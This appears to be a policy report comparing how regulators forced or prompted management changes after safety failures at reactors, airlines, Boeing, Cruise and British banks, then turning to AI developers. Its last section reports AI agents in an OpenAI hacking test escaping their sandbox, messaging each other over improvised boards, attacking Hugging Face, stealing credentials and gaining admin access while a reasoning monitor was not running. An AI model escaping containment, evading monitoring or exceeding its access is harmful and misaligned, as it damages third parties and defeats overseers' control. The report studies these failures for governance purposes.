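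The NRC also examined how the company was run. FirstEnergy wrote seven assessments of management and human performance, including one on corporate management and another on why its quality checks had missed the corrosion. The NRC inspected this work in three phases, followed by a further check. Grobe (2004), the panel's chairman, wrote in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* that the panel also polled NRC staff for any remaining concerns and added them to a list it had to clear before the restart.

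FirstEnergy made "significant personnel changes", according to the Toledo Blade's *Davis-Besse stirs again* (2004). The NRC's letter approving the restart does not name anyone who left or make anyone's departure a condition. These departures therefore look more voluntary than the ones at Philadelphia Electric, although three phases of management inspection gave FirstEnergy strong reason to make changes. The newspaper was more worried about the NRC, and doubted that the agency had fixed the lax oversight that had let the corrosion go so far.

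The NRC was much firmer about conditions after the restart. It wanted independent assessments every year for five years, covering operations, engineering, safety culture and the company's handling of known problems, and an extra inspection of the reactor's cooling system between refuelings. On February 26, 2004, the NRC (2004) asked FirstEnergy to consent to these conditions, adding that the plant could not restart without them and that the agency would impose them even if the company refused. The NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2004) took effect when the agency issued it on March 8, the day it approved the restart, and the plant started up that month.

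Agency documents can therefore say that a company agreed to a requirement when refusing would have changed only the paperwork. A company's claim that a resignation was its own idea may be misleading in the same way.

The order also let the NRC use independent assessments to check whether the changes lasted. The agency reviewed 20 of them between 2004 and 2009, according to Nuclear Engineering International. FirstEnergy could more easily change the separate promises in its restart report. The approval letter asked the company only to notify the NRC in writing if it wanted to revise them or could not meet the schedule.

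### Tokyo Electric

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority had to decide whether Tokyo Electric, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was fit to run any reactor. The company wanted to restart two of its seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan. In 2017 the regulator publicly questioned the company's chairman and its new president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa, and asked for written commitments. The company's promises included seeing the Fukushima cleanup through and not putting profit ahead of safety. The regulator accepted the company as eligible on condition that it write these commitments into the plant's binding safety rules.

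In September 2020 an employee at the plant used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room, and inspectors later found that intruder detectors had been out of order for long periods. In April 2021 the regulator barred the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. The order did not require anyone to leave their job, and it would last until inspections showed that the company could be trusted to correct its own problems.

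Tokyo Electric replaced the head of its nuclear division and the plant's superintendent later that year. Kobayakawa had given the regulator the company's assurances in 2017, but he kept his job and took a pay cut. The regulator lifted the ban in December 2023, after it had carried out further inspections and reassessed the company's eligibility. The company still needed the local authorities' agreement, and it did not start Unit 6 until January 2026.

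This regulator used its power over the restart to get binding commitments from the company's leaders, but let the company choose those leaders, which avoids the problem of officials picking executives. The commitments did not prevent the security failures, and when those became known, the regulator relied on the fuel ban and more inspections.

### Three airlines

In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, after a fire started among oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had wrongly packed as cargo. The next month, the airline agreed with the FAA to stop flying while it corrected safety problems that inspectors had found. To resume flights, it needed the FAA's approval and a new finding by the Department of Transportation that it was fit, which required officials to review its managers again.

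A flight attendants' union argued that the airline was still unfit. The department disagreed, and ValuJet resumed flights on September 30 with the same president, Lewis Jordan. The department could have used the fitness test to require a new president before flights resumed, but it did not. ValuJet didn't hire a new chief executive, Joseph Corr, until November, so his arrival does not explain why the department had found the airline fit. Jordan stayed on as chairman.

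India's aviation regulator has been more willing to act against individuals. In June 2025 it ordered Air India to remove three officials, including a divisional vice president, from all work on crew scheduling. The airline had reported that it had assigned flights to pilots who lacked the required licensing, rest or recent experience. The regulator wanted the three in non-operational jobs until Air India had reformed its scheduling, and told the airline to begin disciplinary proceedings against them. It also warned that the airline could lose its permission to fly if there were further violations. Air India complied and put its chief operations officer in direct charge of its control center.

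The order came about a week after an Air India flight crashed in Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, but it concerned the scheduling violations and did not blame the officials for the crash. The airline had disclosed the violations itself. People may become less willing to report violations if they expect to lose their jobs as a result. The regulator could reasonably reply that it couldn't leave crew scheduling to officials who had repeatedly broken the rules.

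In December 2025 India's largest airline, IndiGo, canceled thousands of flights because it had not planned properly for new limits on pilots' working hours. The regulator made it reduce its schedule and demanded explanations from its chief executive and its chief operating officer, who was also its accountable manager. The following month the regulator fined the airline, cautioned the chief executive and warned the chief operating officer. It ordered IndiGo to relieve only the senior vice president in charge of the operations control center of his duties, and not to give him another accountable post.

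Air India and IndiGo kept flying throughout. Together with their subsidiaries they carry most of India's domestic passengers, so the regulator could hardly threaten to ground either for long. Removing an official was much less disruptive. By contrast, once Peach Bottom had closed, the NRC could wait for a plan it was willing to approve.

### Boeing and Cruise

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, refused to let Boeing increase production of the MAX, and gave it 90 days to produce a plan to fix its quality control.

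In February, Boeing removed the head of the 737 MAX program. In March it announced that its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, would leave by the end of the year, that its chairman would not seek reelection, and that the head of its commercial airplane business would retire immediately. No published FAA order required these changes. Boeing's biggest customers were also angry about late deliveries, and several airline chiefs had asked to meet its directors without Calhoun. The FAA's limit on production added to the pressure, but the airlines could have forced him out without it. The FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, more than a year after a new chief executive took over, so his appointment alone had not satisfied the agency.

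In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless vehicle run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. The Cruise vehicle struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the company had not at first disclosed the dragging.

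Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned less than a month after the suspension, which had not required anyone to leave. One of his cofounders followed, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives. A law firm that investigated the company's response to the accident blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, among other failings. Cruise had still not resumed its driverless service in California when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

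### Who decided?

| Case | What the regulator's documents required | Who left or moved | Ordered or volunteered | What allowed operation to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | A recovery plan that the NRC would approve | Plant managers and shift superintendents, then the president and chief executive | Volunteered, after the NRC put the first plan aside | Approved plan, inspections, commissioners' vote |
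| Davis-Besse | Repairs, a root-cause analysis and a completed checklist; later, outside assessments | Unnamed personnel | Apparently volunteered | Completed checklist and an order on future assessments |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | Binding safety commitments, then a ban on moving fuel | Head of the nuclear division and plant superintendent | Volunteered | Better inspection results, a second eligibility review, local consent |
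| ValuJet | FAA approval and a new finding of fitness | The president gave up that post, but only after the restart | Volunteered | Both approvals |
| Air India | Removal of three officials from crew scheduling | Those three officials | Ordered | It never stopped flying |
| IndiGo | A smaller schedule; removal of one senior vice president from his post | That senior vice president | Ordered | It never stopped flying |
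| Boeing | A quality plan and a limit on production | Chief executive, chairman and other executives | No published order | The FAA later allowed higher production |
| Cruise | Suspension of driverless permits | Chief executive, a cofounder and nine other executives | No published order | It did not resume in California |

The Indian orders applied to three scheduling officials and a senior vice president, while the chief executives of Philadelphia Electric, Boeing and Cruise all left without an order. One likely reason for this difference is that a regulator can usually tie a bad crew roster to the person responsible for it much more easily than to the chief executive. Another is that a chief executive can afford a long legal fight, as Forest's did. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that a regulator that wants to change a company's top management will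 usually impose a shutdown or a production limit and leave the decision to the board.

To judge whether a departure was voluntary, it helps to ask whether the company could have resumed operation without it. ValuJet resumed under the same president, and regulators lifted the fuel ban on Kobayakawa's company while he was still in charge. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had already refused to continue reviewing a plan that focused on the plant. Boeing never stopped building aircraft, so the question has no clear answer there.

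The distinction also matters to the people who leave. An official removed by an order can read the allegations and may be able to challenge them, although the Indian orders took effect quickly. An executive who resigns after a private conversation can do neither, but he may find another job more easily. A shift superintendent whose employer takes him off duty to impress the regulator is worse off, since he can lose his license without the regulator ever deciding whether he deserved to.

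Volunteered changes are also easier to reverse. Kemper could move to another senior nuclear job at Philadelphia Electric and help judge whether Peach Bottom was ready, whereas the order barred IndiGo's senior vice president from moving to another accountable post. A regulator that cares about a particular departure should therefore make the company's promise a license condition, as the NRC did at Three Mile Island.

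Pate objected to another common response, which is to leave managers in place and surround them with people to watch them. Philadelphia Electric was adding inspectors, advisers and review committees, partly because it thought the NRC wanted them. He accepted that some were necessary but thought that together they would weaken the managers in charge and signal that the company had no faith in them. The NRC was more favorable, calling the board's new nuclear committee a useful addition that went beyond its requirements. Pate's argument is strongest if the company has already replaced its weak managers. If it hasn't, extra checks may be the only protection available until it does.

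### What the record leaves out

Pate marked his letter "private & confidential". The details of the chairman's private meeting and the official's phone call are public largely because Pate wrote them down and then asked the company to show the letter to the NRC. If he had made his case to the directors only in conversation, Austin and Everett would probably appear to have decided to retire. Similar conversations may have taken place at Boeing or Cruise, but the lack of a published order doesn't show whether they did.

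The best-known cases are also a poor sample, because sleeping operators, a hole in a reactor and a chief executive's resignation all make the news, while a company that fixes its problems under the same managers usually doesn't. Peach Bottom had another sleeping scandal in 2007, this time among its security guards, when a different company, Exelon, ran the plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the NRC neither shut the reactors nor fined Exelon or the guards. It issued a "White" finding, the second-lowest of its four grades. The Union pointed out that the earlier operators had slept deliberately and that managers had known and tolerated it, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. But because the NRC didn't shut the reactors in 2007, it had no restart to approve and no need for another report assessing the plant's managers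 by name.

A fairer sample would start with every plant in trouble, whatever happened to its managers. The NRC's lists could help identify these plants. In a July 1988 briefing, Murley named four that needed the agency's authorization to operate because of significant weaknesses: Peach Bottom, Pilgrim in Massachusetts, and the Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry and Sequoyah. A researcher could record who ran each plant when it closed, who ran it when it reopened, and what the NRC had asked for in between. This sample would still miss plants whose owners replaced a manager early enough to stay off the list.

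## Whether management tests and replacements improve safety

Even with a complete list of troubled plants, a researcher could easily overestimate how much new managers improve safety. Companies and regulators usually replace managers after a bad year. Because a bad year is partly bad luck, the next year would probably have been better even under the old managers.

### Bad years and bad luck

Suppose that 100 identical plants each average four safety incidents a year, and that the incidents happen randomly and independently, so the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. Most plants will have between two and six incidents in a given year, but about five will have eight or more, and those five will average about 8.7. If only those five replace their managers, their average will fall to about four the next year even if the new managers change nothing.

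| Plants | Number | Average incidents, first year | Average incidents, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight or more incidents in the first year, managers replaced | About 5 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| Fewer than eight, managers kept | About 95 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Using the other 95 plants as a comparison group makes the error slightly larger. Their average rises in the second year because the first-year figure left out the unluckiest plants. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that new managers prevent about five incidents per plant each year, when they prevent none.

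Some real plants have bad years because they are badly run. Suppose that 10 of the 100 plants average seven incidents a year and the other 90 still average four. About nine plants will now have eight or more incidents in a year, but only about four of those will be badly run. The nine will average about 9.1 incidents that year and 5.4 the next, again without any change of managers. A regulator that relied on one year's count would replace the managers of about five ordinary plants and miss about six of the ten bad ones. Waiting five years would separate the two groups better, since the ordinary plants would average 20 incidents over that time and the bad ones 35, but bad managers would stay in charge longer.

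Regression to the mean is less of a problem when the regulator acts on direct evidence about managers, such as operators sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, which a run of bad luck doesn't explain. But a researcher who judges the new managers by counting incidents still needs to know whether the old managers' last count was unusually high.

### What else changes after an accident

New managers often arrive along with new money and staff, as they did at Three Mile Island, and any improvement may be due to those. Closer inspection may also improve safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of how American reactors got their licenses, found that reactors whose operating licenses took longer to review later had lower rates of reportable safety events, even after controls for many other differences between reactors. This is a correlation, and it concerns scrutiny before a reactor opens. But if scrutiny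 does make reactors safer, some of the improvement after a change of management is due to inspectors, who usually visit a troubled plant more often. More inspection can also make a plant look worse for a while, because inspectors find more violations when they look harder.

Long outages distort the figures too. A reactor that isn't running can't have an emergency shutdown, so a plant's yearly count of emergency shutdowns falls during an outage, whoever manages it. Counting incidents per hour of operation avoids this problem.

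Some counts also depend on managers' honesty. In France, nuclear plant managers declare safety events to the authority themselves (Bizet, 2017). A plant may therefore look more dangerous when a new manager encourages staff to report problems, or safer when a manager who fears dismissal reports fewer of them. Events that are hard to hide, such as unplanned shutdowns, are a better measure.

### Reactors that changed owners

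Sales of American reactors provide a partial test of whether new management improves safety. After states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The new owners sold power at market prices instead of the regulated prices the utilities had charged. Some policymakers worried that these companies would ignore safety, and others expected them to manage the reactors better.

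Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same period at reactors they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all reactors. She found that safety improved after the sales.

In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction) at the reactors that changed hands. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers had found that the plants' output rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, so the plants did not become safer by running less.

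This study is less vulnerable to regression to the mean than a study of troubled plants, because the sales mostly followed from changes in electricity markets rather than a bad year at the plant. But a sale changes much more than the management. Hausman hypothesized that owners had a reason to improve management and maintenance because an outage now cost them large profits. A new owner could also have kept the old plant manager and paid him a bonus for avoiding outages, in which case any improvement would not be evidence for replacing him.

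The improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the figures on initiating events, which they define as unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms in the same volume of the journal.

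The dependence on those two years is a serious weakness. Half of the sales had taken place by 2001, so if new owners had quickly brought in better managers, the benefit should have started to appear well before 2008. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove there was no benefit, especially with events this rare, but the evidence is too fragile to support the claim that changing a reactor's management makes it safer.

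Hausman also stressed that her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. Owners avoid incidents partly because a closure would cost them money. If she is right, her results are better evidence for the threat of a shutdown than for letting a regulator judge individual managers. She cautioned that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may stop paying for some repairs.

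### What British banks told their regulator

Standing approval has had a broader evaluation, which measured opinions more than outcomes. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, reviewed the British regime for senior managers after almost five years. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on the agency's data, interviews with practitioners and advisers, a survey of its own supervisors, and a voluntary survey sent to 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied.

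Among the senior managers who replied, 94 percent said the regime had changed behavior in the industry for the better. A smaller share, 83 percent, said the same about their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues. About 70 percent of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

The survey's main weakness is that respondents were telling their own regulator whether their own work had been worthwhile. One part went to the senior manager responsible for overseeing the regime at each firm, and the other to the department that ran it. The PRA acknowledged that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates is hard to interpret and called for caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the survey covered less than 10 percent of the roughly 1,500 firms under the regime. This matters less, since 120 well-chosen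 firms could give a reasonable picture of the industry.

The evaluation also cited a survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an independent body. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organization took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. Employees have less reason than compliance staff to praise the regime, so their answers are better evidence. But the survey had no comparison group and covered a widening range of employees, so some of the increase may reflect a change in who answered.

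Pay data provided a more objective measure. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut the bonus of someone responsible. The regime for banks began midway through that period, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. The PRA did not test whether banks with approved managers failed less often, lost less money or broke fewer rules.

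### Few refusals and few penalties

In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers. It approved 1,146, including some submitted the previous year, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA interviewed about 5 percent of candidates. By the time of the evaluation, it had never formally rejected anyone.

A regulator that never refuses a candidate may be approving everyone who fills in the form correctly, or unsuitable candidates may be dropping out before the decision. Firms may avoid proposing anyone likely to fail, and they can withdraw an application, perhaps after an official hints that it will be refused. The PRA described the approval process as an effective way to screen candidates. That may be true, but the figures don't show how many of the 98 candidates who withdrew were unsuitable and how many had changed their minds. It is also impossible to observe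 how they would have performed, because they never took the job.

The PRA rarely used its power to approve someone for a limited time or on a condition, such as learning a particular skill. In four and a half years it gave 24 time-limited approvals and no conditional ones. It thought candidates disliked these approvals because the law generally required the PRA to publish them. A regulator designing a similar compromise for a license condition may find that it goes unused if it publicly embarrasses the candidate.

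Penalties were rare too. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and the cases it had brought mostly involved older rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, had 34 investigations and one successful enforcement action in almost five years, according to Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. These early counts could reflect better behavior, slow investigations, or a rule that is too hard to enforce. The PRA believed the regime worked mainly through supervision, by making clear whom officials should question when something went wrong.

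### Why Britain is loosening the rules

In April 2026 the British government confirmed most of the changes to the regime that it had proposed the previous year. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), regulators will be able to let firms fill some senior posts without regulatory approval, provided the firms assess the candidates and notify the regulator. These managers will have the same duties as those who need approval. The government will also remove from statute the rule that firms must certify less senior staff every year, and will let regulators give conditional and time-limited approvals without the formal notices that had discouraged their use.

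The main reason was cost. The government and the two regulators want to halve the regime's burden as part of a plan for economic growth. Firms complained that they had to carry out thousands of individual assessments every year and that the certificate had become a formality. The Treasury concluded that several statutory requirements did not further improve governance or conduct.

A minority of the 58 respondents to the government's consultation disagreed. Some warned that firms would apply inconsistent standards, or that a foreign parent company might press its British bank to appoint someone unsuitable. Others thought supervisors would lose a useful source of information about who was leaving and joining.

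The reforms are weak evidence that approval doesn't work. Many of the responses came from firms that pay for the regime, and a firm can believe that clear responsibilities improve behavior and still think it fills in too many forms. The government also kept approval for some senior posts. The PRA wrote in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) that people widely regard the regime as having made financial firms safer, which is again a statement about opinion.

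The regulators made a first set of smaller changes in April 2026, and the FCA (2026) said they planned to consult on wider ones later in the year. The wider changes depend on new legislation, which the government had included in a financial services bill, according to the law firm HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

### Hospital directors in England

English health care has a weaker test, and its results were worse. Under 2014 regulations, health care providers must make sure their directors are fit and proper. The employer does the checking, so the test is closer to the banks' annual certificates than to approval by a regulator.

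In July 2018 a health minister asked Tom Kark, a barrister, to review the test. Kark later told the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into the murders of babies at an English hospital, that many people believed the test was not working. An earlier report on a Liverpool health trust, whose board had seriously mismanaged services, had recommended looking into the test.

The government published Kark's *A Review of the Fit and Proper Person Test* in February 2019. According to Davidson's summary in the Health Service Journal, the test had "few fans", did not ensure that directors were fit for their posts, and did not stop unfit directors from moving to another job in the system. Kark examined how the test operated and did not measure whether it made patients safer, but it is unlikely to protect them much if unfit directors can easily move from one hospital to another.

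Davidson thought the review sounded tougher than it was. He also argued that employers had little trouble judging competence but found it much harder to decide whether a director was of "good character".

The UK government at first accepted two of Kark's seven recommendations in principle, according to its *NHS leaders*: new standards of competence and a central database of directors' qualifications and employment history. NHS Providers, which represents the hospitals, objected in *Views of trusts must be heard* (2019) that the government had not properly consulted the trusts that run them. It also pointed out that a trust's whole board is responsible for everything that happens there, which makes it harder to blame one director.

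NHS England's *Appendix 1 recommendations from the Kark Review 2019* records that the government later also accepted mandatory references for directors and an extension of the test to other health bodies. But the government rejected a power to disbar directors for serious misconduct. That power would have dealt most directly with the problem of unfit directors finding new jobs, because a hospital warned about a candidate by a database or references may still hire him. NHS England's *New standards for NHS board members* describes the framework that followed.

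### Possible harms

Replacing a manager can also make a plant less safe. Someone who has run a plant for 15 years knows which pumps are unreliable and which procedures the staff ignore, which even a well-qualified newcomer would not know. The risk is probably greatest when several experienced people leave at once. Neither the reactor studies nor the bank evaluation measured this loss, so its size is unknown.

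There is more evidence on whether people become reluctant to take senior posts. In the PRA survey, 83 percent of firms said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill. A few had trouble finding heads of operations or chief risk officers, and a few thought fewer people wanted to be outside directors. Others blamed a general shortage of the right skills. The survey did not include people who had decided against applying, so it may have missed some of this reluctance.

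Some of the people the PRA interviewed worried that firms would choose "safe" candidates who resembled the previous manager. The PRA had too little data to confirm or reject this. If it happens, it could defeat the purpose of replacing managers after a failure, since the new manager would have the same habits as the previous one.

Half the firms thought the industry had become more averse to risk. In a nuclear or chemical plant, that might improve safety if managers became quicker to stop work when something looked wrong, but it would help less if they spent their time documenting decisions to protect themselves. Some firms connected the change to uncertainty about how much they had to document.

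Fear of punishment can also encourage concealment. Banks and insurers must notify the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, although there were about 7,850 senior posts. It called the total number of notifications modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to notify. The low number for senior managers could mean they behaved well, or that firms preferred to let people leave quietly. Firms were also nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference, and the PRA worried that references might be too punitive in some cases.

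Standing approval can also leave a post without a permanent holder at a bad time. A British bank that unexpectedly loses a senior manager can fill the post for up to 12 weeks without approval. Until April 2026 it had to obtain approval for a permanent replacement within that period, but now it only has to apply. The PRA has confirmed that the 12-week rule can cover someone who leaves because of poor performance. The PRA also cut its median decision time for senior managers from 62 days to 28. A regulator that orders a manager's removal at short notice from a plant that is still running needs a similar arrangement, or the plant may have nobody in charge of safety while officials consider the successor.

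### What a better study would compare

None of these works can show whether ordering a company to replace its managers improves safety, because none compares companies that received such an order from a regulator with similar companies that kept their managers. The bank and hospital reviews examined tests that mostly apply before anything has gone wrong, and in the reactor sales the owners chose their own managers.

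A better study would take plants with equally bad records over several years and compare those that replaced their managers with those that did not. It would record who left, how senior they were and whether the regulator ordered the change. It would also account for spending, staffing, inspections and time spent shut down, follow the plants for several years, and measure events that managers can't easily hide.

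Even then, a regulator may order replacements at the plants that worry it most, for reasons that don't appear in the data. A researcher could get around this by using a rule that treats similar companies differently. For example, American bank regulators gain the power to dismiss executives when a bank's capital falls below a set level, so a researcher could compare banks just below that level with banks just above it. But regulators gain other powers at the same point, and a bank's losses are only loosely comparable to a reactor's accidents.

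Britain's regime applied to banks from March 2016 but to most other financial firms only from December 2019, so a researcher could check whether misconduct fell at the banks first. The planned reforms could provide a second test if regulators end advance approval for some posts earlier than for others. Both tests would measure the effect of standing approval, not of replacements ordered after a failure.

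A researcher could test whether losing an experienced manager is itself dangerous by studying executives who left due to illness or a fixed retirement age, because their departures have little to do with the plant's recent safety record. If incidents rose after these departures, a regulator would have reason to phase in replacements or keep the outgoing manager available as an adviser.

The small number of plants is a harder problem to overcome. If new managers reduced incidents at each plant from four a year to three, a substantial improvement, a one-year study would need about 55 plants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, assuming Poisson counts. A five-year study would need only about 11 plants in each group, if the plants were otherwise identical. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, and regulators have ordered management changes at only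 a few of them. Most plants never have a major accident, so a study of major accidents would need far more plants or far more years.

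## Powers that governments already have over AI developers

Fewer companies develop frontier AI than run nuclear reactors, so a statistical study of their managers is even less practical. A government that wants to change who runs an American developer also has no operating license to suspend, so it can't withhold permission to restart. It has to use laws written for other purposes, or newer AI laws that deal mostly with disclosure. Some of the powers in these laws could stop part of a developer's work, and a few could affect the people in charge, but hardly any could do both.

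### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, and the agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet.

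Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, assembled a timeline largely from the company's own disclosures. According to the timeline, the agents had been getting out for weeks. They began exchanging messages on an improvised message board on May 12. An OpenAI team noticed but did not understand the significance. On June 27, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The repair erased the message board, but the agents soon found another way to communicate.

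About 700 of some 1,200 agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it acknowledged that the software "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

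The most useful evidence about management is the advice of June 27 and the decision to resume testing on July 7. People at OpenAI had warnings but carried on. This looks more like a failure of competence than of integrity, since the team that saw the messages apparently didn't realize what they meant. But the public record does not show who made these decisions or whether any senior executive knew about the warnings. Not For Private Gain also quotes an employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and notes that the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. He may have left for unrelated reasons.

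State officials blamed OpenAI's leadership before the company published its technical report on August 26, so their statements are weak evidence of how its managers behaved. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) used similar words when he subpoenaed the company three weeks later.

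In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state's court filing also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That warning is about how fast AI is advancing, and the passage contains little about how OpenAI's executives run the company.

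OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and better monitoring. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, which supports his point. If several companies made the same mistake, replacing the managers of one may not solve it. However, Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

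In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI could decide for itself when to restart, whereas Philadelphia Electric had needed the NRC's approval to restart Peach Bottom.

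### The federal government

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking technology companies to let the government examine new AI models before release. The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* describes this oversight as voluntary. A company can therefore decline, and because it needs no permit under the order, officials who distrust its managers cannot deny it one or attach conditions.

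The administration was less accommodating toward Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The same month, it barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to two new systems, Mythos and Fable 5, citing national security. The government can evidently restrict the use of a frontier model without a licensing law. For a company with customers worldwide, such a restriction is close to a licensing requirement, because the company cannot sell the model freely until the government lifts it. But unlike a license applicant, who can usually look up the criteria, a company under a ban may have to guess what would satisfy officials.

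The ban could reach managers, but only by nationality. Read literally, it would deny a chief scientist access to the models if he were a foreign national and allow it if he were American, regardless of his competence or honesty. It also creates an opportunity for informal pressure, because a company that badly wants officials to lift a ban may offer to replace an executive they dislike.

On September 29, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, so it concerns how companies are run more directly than the June order does. But it is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. A company could also set up the committee and hire the auditor without replacing any of its managers.

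The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has enforceable powers. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on AI safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The FTC could argue that a developer deceived the public by promising safe testing and doing something else, as it has argued about companies that broke their own privacy policies.

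The FTC's past settlements have reached quite far into how companies are managed. In 2019, Facebook agreed to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify personally that the company was complying. The FTC's 2023 order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly also requires its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up an information security program at certain businesses he goes on to run. Neither order removed anyone from their post. Both companies agreed to settle, so these cases don't establish what the FTC could impose on a developer that refused.

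### AI laws in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides what that governance is. If a developer's framework required a safety director to approve dangerous tests, the state could seek a penalty if the developer skipped that approval. SB 53 would not let the state suspend the tests or object that the director was incompetent.

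A developer can also reduce its obligations by writing a weaker framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did this in May 2026. Its older Preparedness Framework includes a commitment to stop further development when a model reaches "critical" capabilities in areas such as hacking. The framework it wrote for California and the EU omits this commitment and largely covers models used outside the company, whereas the Hugging Face agents were running in an internal test. If the group's reading is right, OpenAI chose to make the less relevant framework the one the state can enforce.

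New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers must also register with the state, which resembles licensing more closely, but the law sets no fitness test for the people who run them. The office in charge belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already assesses the character and fitness of people who run banks and insurers. New York therefore has officials with relevant experience, but they cannot apply it to AI developers.

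These state laws may not last. California Attorney General Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A successful attempt could override SB 53 but would be less likely to affect the much older state laws on charities.

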